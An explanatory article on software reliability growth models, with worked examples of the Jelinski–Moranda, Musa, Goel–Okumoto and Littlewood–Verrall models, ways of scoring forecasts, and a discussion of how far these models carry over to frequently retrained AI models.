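# Software reliability growth models under changing code, and what they imply for frequently updated AI models

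## What does a software reliability growth model measure, and what does it assume?

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. A software reliability growth model (or growth model) is a statistical model that forecasts this probability from the program's failure history. Testers record each failure and the amount of use that preceded it, programmers repair the defect that caused it, and the model extrapolates the trend in failures. Engineers published the first such models in the early 1970s. Researchers had proposed about 200 by 2021, according to *An SRGM Considering Mutual Fault Dependency* (Haque and Ahmad, 2021).

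People usually use software reliability growth models to decide when to stop testing. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives a worked example in which testers had seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. According to the fitted model, the failure rate had fallen from roughly 13 per hour at the start of testing to 0.85 per hour. The target was 0.05 per hour, and the best estimate was that reaching it would take another 4.9 hours of testing, with 95% confidence that 10.2 hours would be enough.

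### Why a deterministic program fails at unpredictable times

Suppose a word processor crashes whenever someone pastes a table into a footnote. The crash itself isn't random, because the same paste into the same document will cause it every time until a programmer repairs the code. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) points out that when and why hardware fails can vary from one trial to the next, and that hardware parts wear out, which code does not.

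The crashes nevertheless come at unpredictable times. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, attributes this to not knowing which untried inputs will make the program fail or which inputs users will supply next. If the developers had known that tables in footnotes crash the program, they would have fixed the code. Programmers also cannot be sure that a fix works, and even after a perfect fix they do not know how much more reliable the program has become, because they do not know how often the defect would have caused a failure.

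Some engineers reject this use of probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the practice of applying statistical techniques for random hardware failures to software. They note that standards differ on this: IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts the techniques, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not. The fact that software is deterministic does not settle the matter alone, because the uncertainty lies in the inputs and in what people know about the code. But the objection does point to a real limit, which is that a failure probability applies to code only under a particular pattern of use. The same word processor will have a different failure probability in a law firm that relies heavily on footnotes than in a primary school.

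### Failures, faults and use

A failure is an event in use in which the system does not do what is required of it, but definitions differ on whether the written specification or the user sets the requirement. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) uses the specification. In *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) also uses the user's standard, because many programs have vague or unwritten requirements. By this standard, a writer who loses an article has suffered a failure whether the cause was a bug, another application or a misleading manual. The choice of definition determines which events are recorded as failures.

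A fault is a defect in the code that causes failures on some inputs. The footnote fault may cause a thousand failures, or none if nobody pastes a table into a footnote. Lyu calls the inputs on which a fault causes a failure its "fail set". How often a fault causes failures depends on how large that set is and how often users enter inputs from it. A count of remaining faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability, since ten faults in features that nobody opens may matter less than one in the save command.

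The operational profile is the set of things users ask a system to do and how often they ask for each. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of the profile for a telephone service, in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls without a pager, and 15% are fax calls. A word processor's profile would give heavy weight to typing and saving and very little to tables in footnotes.

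Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Its unit can be a processor hour, a mile or a task. Until 1975 modellers used calendar time. But if an office closes for two weeks, its word processors have no failures, and the measured failure rate falls even though nobody has repaired anything. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, proposed using execution time instead, which is the time a processor spends running the program. Lyu reports substantial evidence that growth models work better with execution time, and he accepts substitutes such as transactions or test cases where it is unavailable. In a Hewlett-Packard study that Musa and Ackerman describe, customers ran a terminal for about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the failure rate per hour of use was more than four times the rate per calendar hour.

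A software reliability growth model estimates failure intensity, or failure rate, and projects it forward. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of use at a given moment. All failures count equally unless the analyst first sorts them by severity and studies each class separately.

### The Poisson process

A Poisson process is a model of events that come one at a time at random moments, like calls reaching a telephone switchboard. The simplest kind has a constant expected rate. If the word processor fails on average once in 50 hours, users should expect 2 failures in 100 hours and 20 in 1,000, and a week with many failures doesn't make failures more or less likely the next week. The chance of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate. For a ten-hour job that is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Musa and Ackerman recommend this version for software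 that doesn't change and has a steady pattern of use, such as the program permanently installed in a computer terminal.

The failure rate should fall as faults are repaired, so assuming a constant rate is misleading. Lyu gives a typical record of 24 failures over 72 hours, with 19 in the first 40 hours and five in the last 32. At a constant rate of one failure every three hours, there would have been about eleven in the last 32 hours. A non-homogeneous Poisson process handles such records by letting the expected rate change over time in a specified way. Failures still arrive at random, but the expected number between any two moments is the area under the rate curve between them, and the probability of seeing none is e raised to minus that area. Many of the differences among growth models are in the shape they give this curve.

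The reason for the falling curve is easiest to see with a few faults. Suppose the word processor has three, which cause failures at rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per hour. Its failure intensity is their sum, 0.111, or one failure in about nine hours. Repairing the worst fault removes 90% of that, whereas repairing the mildest removes less than 1%. Testers also tend to meet the worst fault first, so progress is quick at the start and slow later. If programmers remove each fault at its first failure, the expected intensity after t hours of use is

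λ(t) = λ₁e^(−λ₁t) + λ₂e^(−λ₂t) + λ₃e^(−λ₃t)

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are the rates of the three faults, and each factor e^(−λt) is the chance that the fault in question has not yet shown itself and is still in the program. After 100 hours the sum is about 0.0046, one failure in some 218 hours.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

That formula assumes that no new faults are added, that each fault's failure rate stays constant, that each fault is completely removed the first time it causes a failure, and that t accurately measures use. Growth models in general rely on six assumptions of this sort, in some form. The models that come up most often are Jelinski–Moranda (1972), Littlewood–Verrall (1973), Musa's basic execution-time model (1975), Goel–Okumoto (1979) and the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto (1984). Some of them need only weaker versions of certain assumptions.

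1. Nobody adds new code. The program changes only through repairs, so the stock of faults can only shrink. Wood (1997), in *Software reliability growth models*, compared this with practice at the computer maker Tandem, where new code arrived during system testing and could raise the total number of defects. None of the five growth models in Pai's survey has a term for newly written features.

2. The operational profile is stable, and testing resembles later use. Both of Musa's models need this. Littlewood and Strigini doubt it for office software, which often changes the way its users work. A mismatch between test and field is tolerable if its size is known: Hewlett-Packard's engineers worked one terminal so hard that its failure rate in testing was nearly 48,000 times their estimate of the rate in the field. They applied the same ratio to a second terminal and predicted 1.41% failures per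 year, against 1.58% observed. That is a single success, with two similar products.

3. Programmers repair each fault when it first causes a failure. Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto make the repair instantaneous. Musa's models tolerate delay provided that the analyst ignores repeat failures from a fault already on the list, which in turn requires someone to recognise that two crashes have the same cause.

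4. Repairs add no faults. Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto again take this literally. Musa and Ackerman allow for imperfect corrections, though their curves still only go down. Littlewood–Verrall goes furthest: it treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw, so a fix can leave the program worse than before. The National Research Council regards faulty repairs as the most important reason why growth models have, at best, limited use for predicting the reliability of software in development.

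5. Failures are independent of one another. Lyu cites a study of 15 projects that found no significant correlation in the failure data. Haque and Ahmad nevertheless call the assumption untrue of real testing, because repairing one fault sometimes removes others or introduces new ones, and they offer a model with dependent faults. The two claims are compatible. Failures can arrive without any visible pattern while the faults behind them remain entangled in the code.

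6. The record measures use correctly and contains the failures that occurred. No model can relax this one, since a missing failure and a repaired fault look the same in the data. For software in the field, Musa and Ackerman suggest building usage meters into the product and encouraging customers to report minor failures as well as major ones.

Some models also assume that all faults are equally likely to cause failures. *Reliability growth models* (Sommerville, 2008) explains that in the Jelinski–Moranda model, every repair therefore improves the program by the same amount. Musa's basic model makes the same assumption. The logarithmic and Littlewood–Verrall models do not, so in them early repairs can improve the program more than late ones, as in the three-fault example.

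### Versions and retraining

A version is the fixed configuration of a program or AI system between one change and the next. Every repair is a change, so a growth model always uses data from a long series of versions. Pooling their failures is reasonable because each version differs from the one before by a single small repair, whose effect the model is meant to describe.

AI models also come in versions, but developers make them differently. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training rather than by hand. They run the model on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Further rounds may use narrower examples or people's ratings of the model's answers. The developers then test the result, freeze the parameters and release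 that version to users. Retraining means changing the parameters by further or repeated training, perhaps to bring in newer data, add a skill or correct failures that users have reported. One round can change a great many parameters at once, so retraining to correct one failure may also affect unrelated behaviour. Developers can also produce a new version without retraining, by changing the standing instructions, filters or tools around the model.

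The UK nuclear industry takes the strictest view of how a change affects old evidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that its assessors treat a program as new after any modification, however small, and give it no credit for its predecessor's record. To claim with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, assessors need about 4,600 representative demands without a failure, and under this rule they start counting again each time the code changes. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, applies the same condition to operating hours. Nearly 500,000 failure-free hours can support a claim of 100,000 hours between failures, but only if the software was identical throughout.

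Growth models use far more of the old data, and a failure from the first hour of testing still affects the forecast hundreds of repairs later. Neither policy suits a system that developers replace every few weeks. Under the nuclear rule, they may retire a version before it has had enough use to support a useful estimate. With a growth model, the estimate rests largely on failures in versions that nobody runs any more. The practical problem is how much anyone can infer from a system's failures once the system has changed.

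## How do the Jelinski–Moranda and Musa models turn failure times into a forecast?

The Jelinski–Moranda model (1972) is the simplest of the growth models, and many later ones build on it. Its two unknowns are N, the number of faults in the program when testing starts, and φ, the failure rate that each fault contributes. An analyst estimates both from the times between failures, then uses them in a formula to calculate the forecast. Musa's models work similarly, but with different assumptions about how much each repair lowers the failure rate.

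### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, and each causes failures at a rate of 0.1 per hour. Together they produce 10 failures an hour, so testers wait six minutes on average for the first one. The programmers remove the fault responsible, 99 faults remain, and the intensity drops to 9.9 an hour. After 50 repairs it is 5 an hour. When a single fault is left, the intensity is 0.1 an hour and the average wait is ten hours. In general, the intensity before failure i is

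λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

because the programmers have by then removed i − 1 faults. A graph of intensity against the number of repairs is a straight line sloping down to zero.

Between two failures nobody changes the program, so the rate is constant and the ordinary Poisson process applies. The chance of waiting longer than t hours for failure i is e^(−λᵢt). The probability density of a wait of length tᵢ, meaning its probability per hour of waiting time, is therefore

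f(tᵢ) = φ(N − i + 1) · e^(−φ(N − i + 1)tᵢ)

### Estimating N and φ

Nobody knows N or φ in advance. The usual way to estimate them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed record most probable. The model treats the waits as independent, so the likelihood of a record of n failures is the product of their densities:

L(N, φ) = ∏ φ(N − i + 1) · e^(−φ(N − i + 1)tᵢ), for i = 1 to n

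To find the maximum, the analyst takes the logarithm of L and sets its derivatives to zero. The derivative with respect to φ gives

φ = n / Σ(N − i + 1)tᵢ

which is the number of failures divided by the hours of testing, with each hour counted once for every fault still in the program. The derivative with respect to N gives

Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = φ Σtᵢ

Substituting the first equation into the second leaves one equation with N as the only unknown, which a computer solves by trial and error. This equation depends on the failure record only through n and two sums, which *Some Aspects of a Software Reliability Problem* (2020) labels A = Σtᵢ and B = Σi·tᵢ. A is the total test time, and B is larger when the long waits between failures come late.

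The order of the waits therefore matters a great deal, as the table shows with invented records of five failures each. The first three rows contain the same five waits, which add up to 15 hours.

| Waits between failures (hours) | Sum of failure times ÷ length of test | Estimate of N | Estimate of φ (per hour) | Expected wait for the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 10 hours |
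| 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 | 2.80 | 12 | 0.034 | 4.2 hours |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.67 | infinite | 0 | 3 hours |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1.84 | 5 | 0.088 | no further failure |

In the third row the waits get shorter, so the program seems to be getting worse. The Jelinski–Moranda formula cannot produce a rising failure rate. The closest it can come is a nearly constant rate, which it gives when N is very large and φ very small, because removing five faults from a million barely changes the rate. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as N increases and φ shrinks to keep Nφ near the observed five failures in 15 hours, so no finite N maximizes it.

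Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, found exactly when the estimate of N is infinite. As Littlewood and Sofer explain in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, this happens when the least-squares line through the waits, plotted in order, is flat or slopes downwards. A theorem by Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, leads to the same condition through the ratio in the table's second column. The estimate is infinite if that ratio is at least (n + 1)/2, which is 3 for five failures, meaning that the failures came, on average, no earlier than about the middle of the test.

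The theorem also shows that if the ratio is at most n/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is 2.19 for five failures, the best estimate of N equals the number of failures already seen. Under the model, the program then has no faults left, as in the last row.

Both extremes occur in real projects. Littlewood and Sofer fitted the model to Musa's published failure records. In one system, the estimate of N stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. In another, after every repair from the 25th failure to the 38th, the estimate was that no faults remained, and the program then failed again.

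Researchers disagree about what causes the nonsensical results. Littlewood and Verrall attributed most of them to using the model on programs whose reliability was getting worse. Meinhold and Singpurwalla (1983, cited in Lyu) argued that an infinite estimate casts doubt on the inference method, not the model. This view has some merit, because Littlewood and Sofer point out that even records simulated from the model with a finite N will sometimes show no reliability growth by chance.

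They also give a geometrical reason why N is so hard to estimate. On the graph of intensity against repairs, the data lie at the upper left, near the start of debugging. The line meets the vertical axis at the starting intensity Nφ, close to the data, so the analyst can estimate Nφ fairly well. But the line meets the horizontal axis at N, perhaps far to the right, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate of N a great deal.

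Littlewood and Sofer's remedy is to use the starting intensity and φ as the parameters and average over all pairs of values, weighting each pair by how well it explains the record. For the program that kept appearing perfect, this gave an appreciable probability that no faults were left, but well short of certainty. *Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski--Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) develops another option, least squares, which finds the N and φ that bring the expected waits, 1/(φ(N − i + 1)), closest to the observed ones. Least squares still relies on data from the same end of the line, though.

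Lyu's record of 24 failures, the last after 70.7 hours, shows how large the problem is. By the formulas above, the best estimate of N is 29, which leaves five faults and an expected wait of 8.4 hours for the next failure. But the likelihood falls so slowly on either side of 29 that an approximate 95% range runs from no remaining faults to more than 80. With 80 faults remaining, the expected wait would be 3.3 hours. Musa and Ackerman therefore recommend applying growth models only to fairly large components, of 5,000 lines or more if there are about five faults per thousand lines. Such a component would start with about 25 faults, and judging by Lyu's record, that minimum looks very low.

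### Musa's basic model and Goel–Okumoto

Musa's basic execution-time model (1975) uses the same straight line:

λ(μ) = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀)

Here λ₀ is the failure intensity at the start of testing, μ is the expected number of failures so far, and ν₀ is the number expected if testing went on forever. If each failure leads to the removal of one fault, ν₀ is also the initial number of faults. The Jelinski–Moranda formula has the same form, with N in place of ν₀, Nφ in place of λ₀, and the actual number of failures in place of the expected number.

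For a forecast, the manager needs the intensity as a function of time. Intensity is the rate at which μ grows, so with τ for processor time, dμ/dτ = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀). The solution that starts from zero failures is

μ(τ) = ν₀(1 − e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀))

and its rate of change is

λ(τ) = λ₀e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀)

The intensity falls exponentially because failures bring repairs, repairs lower the failure rate, and fewer failures then mean fewer repairs per hour.

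Goel and Okumoto (1979) arrived at the same curve. In their notation, the expected number of failures by time t is m(t) = N(1 − e^(−bt)) and the intensity is Nb·e^(−bt), so N corresponds to ν₀ and b to λ₀/ν₀. Musa used processor time and also tied the rate per fault to things an engineer can measure. According to Pai, this rate is the number of times the processor could run through the whole program in a unit of time, multiplied by the average number of failures each remaining fault causes per run-through. A team can therefore make a rough forecast before it has any failure data, using values from an earlier release, similar software or published averages.

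Jelinski–Moranda differs from these two models in how it treats random variation. Its N is a fixed number of faults, while in the Goel–Okumoto model N is the expected total number of failures. If N is 100 and the rate is 0.1 per fault per hour, both models give an expected total of about 63 failures in the first ten hours. If testers see 70, then under Jelinski–Moranda 30 faults remain and the intensity is 3 failures an hour. Under Goel–Okumoto the intensity depends only on the time elapsed, so it is 3.7 an hour however many failures occurred. In practice the analyst would also re-estimate the parameters from the 70 failures, which changes both intensities.

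The method of estimation is again maximum likelihood. For failures at times s₁ to sₙ, *Monitoring Software Reliability using Statistical Process control* (2011) gives the likelihood of any non-homogeneous Poisson process as

L = e^(−m(sₙ)) · ∏ λ(sₖ), for k = 1 to n

The product covers the failures at the moments when they happened, and the exponential covers the absence of failures at all other moments. For Goel–Okumoto, setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

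N = n / (1 − e^(−b·sₙ))

The denominator is the share of all failures that should have appeared by time sₙ. If testers have seen 60 failures and that share is three-quarters, N is 80. The value of b comes from a second equation, which must be solved by numerical search. When the failure data show little reliability growth, b shrinks towards zero and N again goes to infinity.

Fitted to Lyu's 24 failures, this model estimates N at about 32, which leaves eight failures to come, with an expected wait of 6.4 hours until the next one. Jelinski–Moranda estimates five remaining failures and a wait of 8.4 hours. Lyu calls the two models indistinguishable for practical purposes, and Pai calls them mathematically equivalent. Their curves are equivalent, but their estimates can differ noticeably when the failure record is short.

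### How much more testing is needed?

Suppose a manager has fitted the basic model and found ν₀ = 100 and λ₀ = 10 failures an hour. The forecast is then

λ(τ) = 10e^(−0.1τ)

After 10 hours, about 63 failures should have occurred, and the intensity is 3.7 failures an hour. After 30 hours, the count should be about 95, and the intensity is 0.5 failures an hour.

To find the further test time needed to bring a present intensity P down to a target T, the manager solves T = P·e^(−(λ₀/ν₀)Δτ) for Δτ:

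Δτ = (ν₀/λ₀) · ln(P/T)

The number of failures to expect along the way, which matters for planning the programmers' work, follows from the straight line:

Δμ = (ν₀/λ₀) · (P − T)

After ten hours of testing, reaching a target of 0.5 failures an hour is predicted to take 20 more hours and reveal 32 more failures. For a target of 0.05 an hour, the figures are 43 hours and 36 failures. Reducing the rate from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore takes 23 hours but reveals only about four or five faults. Once repairs stop, the failure intensity stays constant, so a manager can use the target to calculate the probability of running for a given time without a failure. For eight hours, that probability is 67% at 0.05 failures an hour and about 2% at 0.5.

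The two equations give single figures, but Musa and Ackerman's program also printed ranges for the project in their example. Testers had seen 98 failures, and the fitted total was 105, with 95% limits of 101 and 115. The best estimate was five more failures before the software reached its target, with an upper limit of 14. A separate calculation, based on the staff and computers available, converted processor hours into days, giving a best estimate of 3.3 days and an upper limit of 9.5. Such ranges depend on the basic model being right, and a different curve can change the forecast by much more than they indicate.

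### The Musa–Okumoto model

The basic model assumes that every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, 0.1 failures an hour in the example. That is hard to believe when some faults cause failures far more often than others. After 100 hours, the word processor with three unequal faults had a failure rate of about 0.0046 an hour, but with three equal faults and the same starting rate it would have had 0.0027. Littlewood and Sofer compare using an equal-fault model on a program with unequal faults to fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens out. The resulting estimate of the current failure rate is too low.

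Musa and Okumoto (1984) let each repair help less than the one before:

λ(μ) = λ₀e^(−θμ)

The parameter θ is roughly the fraction by which each failure and its repair reduce the failure intensity. If the intensity starts at 10 failures an hour and θ = 0.02, the first repair lowers it by about 2%, to 9.8, and each later repair lowers the remaining intensity by about 2%. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, notes that the model is closely related to a geometric model of Moranda's, in which every repair multiplies the failure rate by the same constant.

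To bring in time, the analyst again treats the intensity as the rate at which μ grows. Solving dμ/dτ = λ₀e^(−θμ) gives

μ(τ) = (1/θ) · ln(λ₀θτ + 1)

λ(τ) = λ₀ / (λ₀θτ + 1)

The logarithm keeps growing, so there is no final number of failures. Briand (2010), in *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation*, interprets this as the result of imperfect repairs. Barendregt and van Pul's analysis of a model by Littlewood suggests another interpretation. In that model, every fault has its own randomly drawn failure rate. If the number of faults grows without limit while their average rate shrinks to match, the intensity takes the form b/(1 + εt), which is the Musa–Okumoto curve in different notation. On this interpretation, the program contains a vast number of faults, most of which will hardly ever cause a failure.

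The further test time and the further failures to a target are now

Δτ = (1/θ) · (1/T − 1/P)

Δμ = (1/θ) · ln(P/T)

To compare this model with the basic model, we can set θ to 0.0172, so that both curves start at 10 failures an hour and fall to 3.7 after ten hours.

| | Basic model | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the first 10 hours | 63 | 58 |
| Intensity after 10 hours (per hour) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
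| Intensity after 30 hours (per hour) | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Further hours, from hour 10, to reach 0.5 per hour | 20 | 101 |
| Further failures on the way to 0.5 per hour | 32 | 116 |
| Further hours, from hour 10, to reach 0.05 per hour | 43 | 1,148 |
| Further failures on the way to 0.05 per hour | 36 | 250 |

After ten hours of testing, the manager could not easily tell which model is right. Their expected failure counts differ by five, while a Poisson count of about 60 typically varies by about eight by chance. Yet the basic model implies another two days of processor time to reach the stricter target, and Musa–Okumoto implies nearly seven weeks. The manager can keep testing and compare the results with both forecasts. Between hours 10 and 30, the basic model predicts 32 failures and Musa–Okumoto predicts 48, a gap wide enough to favour one of them in most cases. Musa and Ackerman consider the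 logarithmic model particularly suitable when users request some operations far more often than others. If that describes the product, a manager who relies on the basic model alone is likely to promise too early a date.

### The Littlewood–Verrall model

All the models so far assume that a repair, or at least the average repair, improves the program by an amount the formula lays down. Littlewood and Verrall (1973) instead assume that a repair probably, but not certainly, lengthens the time to the next failure. As Tian sets it out, the wait for failure i is exponential with rate λᵢ, and λᵢ is itself a random draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. Its density is

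f(λᵢ) = ψ(i)^α · λᵢ^(α−1) · e^(−ψ(i)λᵢ) / Γ(α)

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The average rate is α/ψ(i), and the analyst usually takes ψ(i) to be β₀ + β₁i or β₀ + β₁i², so that the average falls as repairs accumulate. Suppose α = 2 and a repair raises ψ from 10 to 12 hours. The expected wait for the next failure, ψ(i)/(α − 1), then also rises from 10 to 12 hours. But the two rates are separate draws, and there is a 43% chance that the program is worse after the repair than before. The analyst estimates α, β₀ and β₁ from the record. If β₁ comes out negative, the model describes a program in decline, so it can handle records for which the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of N is infinite.

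### Where the formulas assume a fixed program

Jelinski–Moranda assumes a fixed program by treating N, the initial number of faults, as a constant. The number remaining before failure i is N − i + 1, which starts at N and can only fall, by one at each failure. If programmers add a feature with ten faults after failure 60, the true number remaining rises by ten, but the formula cannot account for the increase. ν₀ has the same role in Musa's basic model, as does N in Goel–Okumoto. Lyu shows that these models and several others are versions of one expression, K(E₀ − E_c), where E₀ is the initial number of faults and E_c is the number corrected so far. This expression can represent changes to the code only through E_c.

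The Musa–Okumoto formula cannot account for a rise in failure intensity caused by new code, although the model may look better suited to a growing program because it has no total number of faults. λ₀ and θ are constant for the whole record, so the intensity depends only on μ, which never decreases. New code would have to raise the intensity without changing μ.

The Littlewood–Verrall model makes the assumption through ψ(i). An individual repair can make the program worse, but the distribution of possible failure rates depends only on i, the position in the sequence of failures. A one-character correction and a release with thousands of new lines would each increase i by one, so the expected improvement would be the same for both.

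Treating the other constants, φ, b, λ₀ and θ, as fixed assumes a stable operational profile. If a new feature draws users away from the old ones, the values of these constants change even if the old code stays the same. In debugging, analysts often know when such a break has occurred, for instance because the testing procedure changed or the team integrated more code. Littlewood and Sofer warn that analysts cannot normally expect growth models to perform well across such a break.

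## How accurate are the forecasts while a program is only being debugged?

Two growth models fitted to the same failures can give very different forecasts, such as the 43 hours and 1,148 hours of further testing in the earlier example. The model that fits past failures better will not necessarily predict later ones better, as a paper by Miller and Ariela Sofer points out in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991).

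Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, warns that forecast errors can come from the model, from the method of estimating its parameters, or from the step that turns those estimates into a prediction. Analysts cannot check these parts separately. Even the usual theory of maximum likelihood does not hold for many growth models, because a program with a finite number of faults can produce only a finite number of failures. Abdel-Ghaly therefore scores the forecasts themselves.

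### Scoring forecasts against the next failure

After each repair, the analyst refits the model to the failures so far, records a forecast of the wait until the next failure, and then observes the actual wait. The table shows five invented waits and the forecasts of two models. Both models treat each wait as exponential, so if the forecast mean is m hours, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/m). Setting t to the observed wait gives the value u.

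| Observed wait (hours) | Wait expected by model A | u for model A | Wait expected by model B | u for model B | B's density ÷ A's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.39 | 5 | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.37 | 5 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.28 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.43 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

In the first row, model A predicted a 39% chance of a failure within four hours, and the failure came at four hours. If a model's probabilities are right, about a tenth of its u values should fall below 0.1 and about half below 0.5. Model A's five values are all below 0.44. If its probabilities were right, the chance of five values that low would be 0.43⁵, or about 1.5%. The failures keep coming sooner than model A predicts, so its forecasts are too optimistic.

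A u-plot shows this on a graph. The analyst sorts the u values and draws a staircase that starts at zero and rises by 1/(n + 1) at each of the n values, which is one sixth here. For a well-calibrated model, the staircase stays near the diagonal. Model A's staircase reaches 0.83 at u = 0.43, which is 0.41 above the diagonal. Model B's staircase is never more than 0.22 from the diagonal.

The u-plot doesn't show the order of the values, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model that is too optimistic for the first half of a project and too pessimistic for the second can have a nearly perfect u-plot. Abdel-Ghaly's thesis adds a second graph, the y-plot, to look for such trends.

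The prequential likelihood ratio compares two models directly. "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential", because the score uses only forecasts that the analyst made before seeing the outcome. For each wait, the analyst divides the probability density that model B gave to the observed time by the density that model A gave it, then multiplies these ratios together. Model A's density at the first wait is e^(−4/8)/8 = 0.076 and model B's is e^(−4/5)/5 = 0.090, which gives the 1.19 in the last column. The product of all five ratios is 5.4, so model B gave the observed series 5.4 times as much probability as model A. The ten-hour wait slightly favoured model A, but not by enough to change the overall result.

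A ratio that keeps climbing is good evidence that one model forecasts better than the other, but both may still be inaccurate. The ratio does penalize wildly fluctuating forecasts, which a u-plot can miss.

### Correcting a model by its past errors

If a model is always wrong in the same direction, the analyst can use the u-plot to correct its forecasts, a method called recalibration.

Suppose model A's expected wait is now 20 hours, which gives a 39% chance of a failure within ten hours. Four of the model's five earlier u values were at or below 0.39, so the height of the staircase at that point is four sixths, and the recalibrated chance is 67%. To recalibrate the whole forecast, the analyst joins the corners of the staircase with straight lines and replaces each of the model's probabilities with the height of the line at that point. This lowers the median wait from 13.9 hours to 9.2.

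Five values are far too few for a dependable correction. With more, the analyst can check whether the correction helps. A recalibrated forecast uses only past errors, so it is still a real forecast, and the analyst can score it against the original model with the same two tests. Brocklehurst and colleagues (1990), in *Recalibrating Software Reliability Models*, found that recalibration improved the forecasts in a large proportion of simulated cases. Littlewood says that it is often possible to improve a model this way in practice. But the method corrects only errors that persist, and a model that has been optimistic so far may not remain optimistic.

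### No model is best everywhere

In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (1986), Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood found that different models can give very different answers for the same program. They offered tests for choosing a model in each application, having given up the search for one that is best in general. Abdel-Ghaly's thesis covers ten models of the time between failures, 18 records of such times, and 11 records of failures counted per period. The models' accuracy varied so much that he considered none of them universally useful.

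There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Miller proved that if use is random and steady and every repair is immediate and perfect, the failure intensity is "completely monotone". Roughly, it falls more and more slowly, the slowing itself gets slower, and so on. The sum of exponentials for the word processor with three faults is an example. Miller also showed that virtually any curve of this kind can come from some program. A two-parameter formula covers only a few of these curves, so there is no reason to expect it to suit every program.

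Sofer and Miller therefore fit the failure rate without assuming a fixed formula. They divide the test into equal periods, estimate a rough failure rate for each, and use least squares to find the completely monotone sequence closest to those rates. They can then calculate the highest and lowest forecasts consistent with that sequence. For example, if an analyst assumes only that the failure rate never rises and that its fall never speeds up, a rate of 3.7 failures an hour that is dropping by 0.37 each hour could stay at 3.7 indefinitely or reach zero in ten hours. Further conditions on the curve narrow this range, but the example shows how much a long-range forecast depends on the choice of formula.

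Sofer and Miller report that Chan used the approach to estimate the current failure rate on real data, recalibrated the resulting forecasts and scored them by the tests described above. The estimates were good, and more robust than those of the models with fixed formulas.

### Faults of very different sizes

One cause of bad forecasts is the assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause failures. The best-known evidence against it is a 1984 study of IBM software by Edward Adams, who worked there. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprint his data on nine major products in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. Adams sorted the faults by the average time a user would have to run the product before a given fault caused a failure.

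| Average time between failures from one fault (years of use) | Share of fixes | Share of failures for a typical user |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups of faults accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent groups accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products. The share of 5,000-year faults, for example, ranged only from 31.2% to 34.3%. IBM heard about such rare faults only because it had so many customers. With 5,000 installations in constant use, a 5,000-year fault causes about one failure a year across all of them.

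Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, uses the study to explain how programs with thousands of faults can still be reliable. He says that more than 60% of the faults were "5000-year" bugs. That figure includes the table's 1,580-year group, but his point still holds. He estimates that Windows XP had more than a million faults, yet the time between Windows failures had risen from about 300 hours in versions 95 and 98 to about 3,000.

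An imaginary program with 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions shows how this affects a forecast. The program starts with 8.4 failures per year of use, and programmers remove each fault perfectly at its first failure. After ten years of use, which can be spread over any number of test machines, the expected number of repairs is 46 and the failure rate is down to 3.2 a year. Another 90 years of use lead to about 145 more repairs but lower the rate only to 1.0. On average, each repair in the first ten years lowers the rate by 0.11 failures a year, compared with 0.015 for each later repair.

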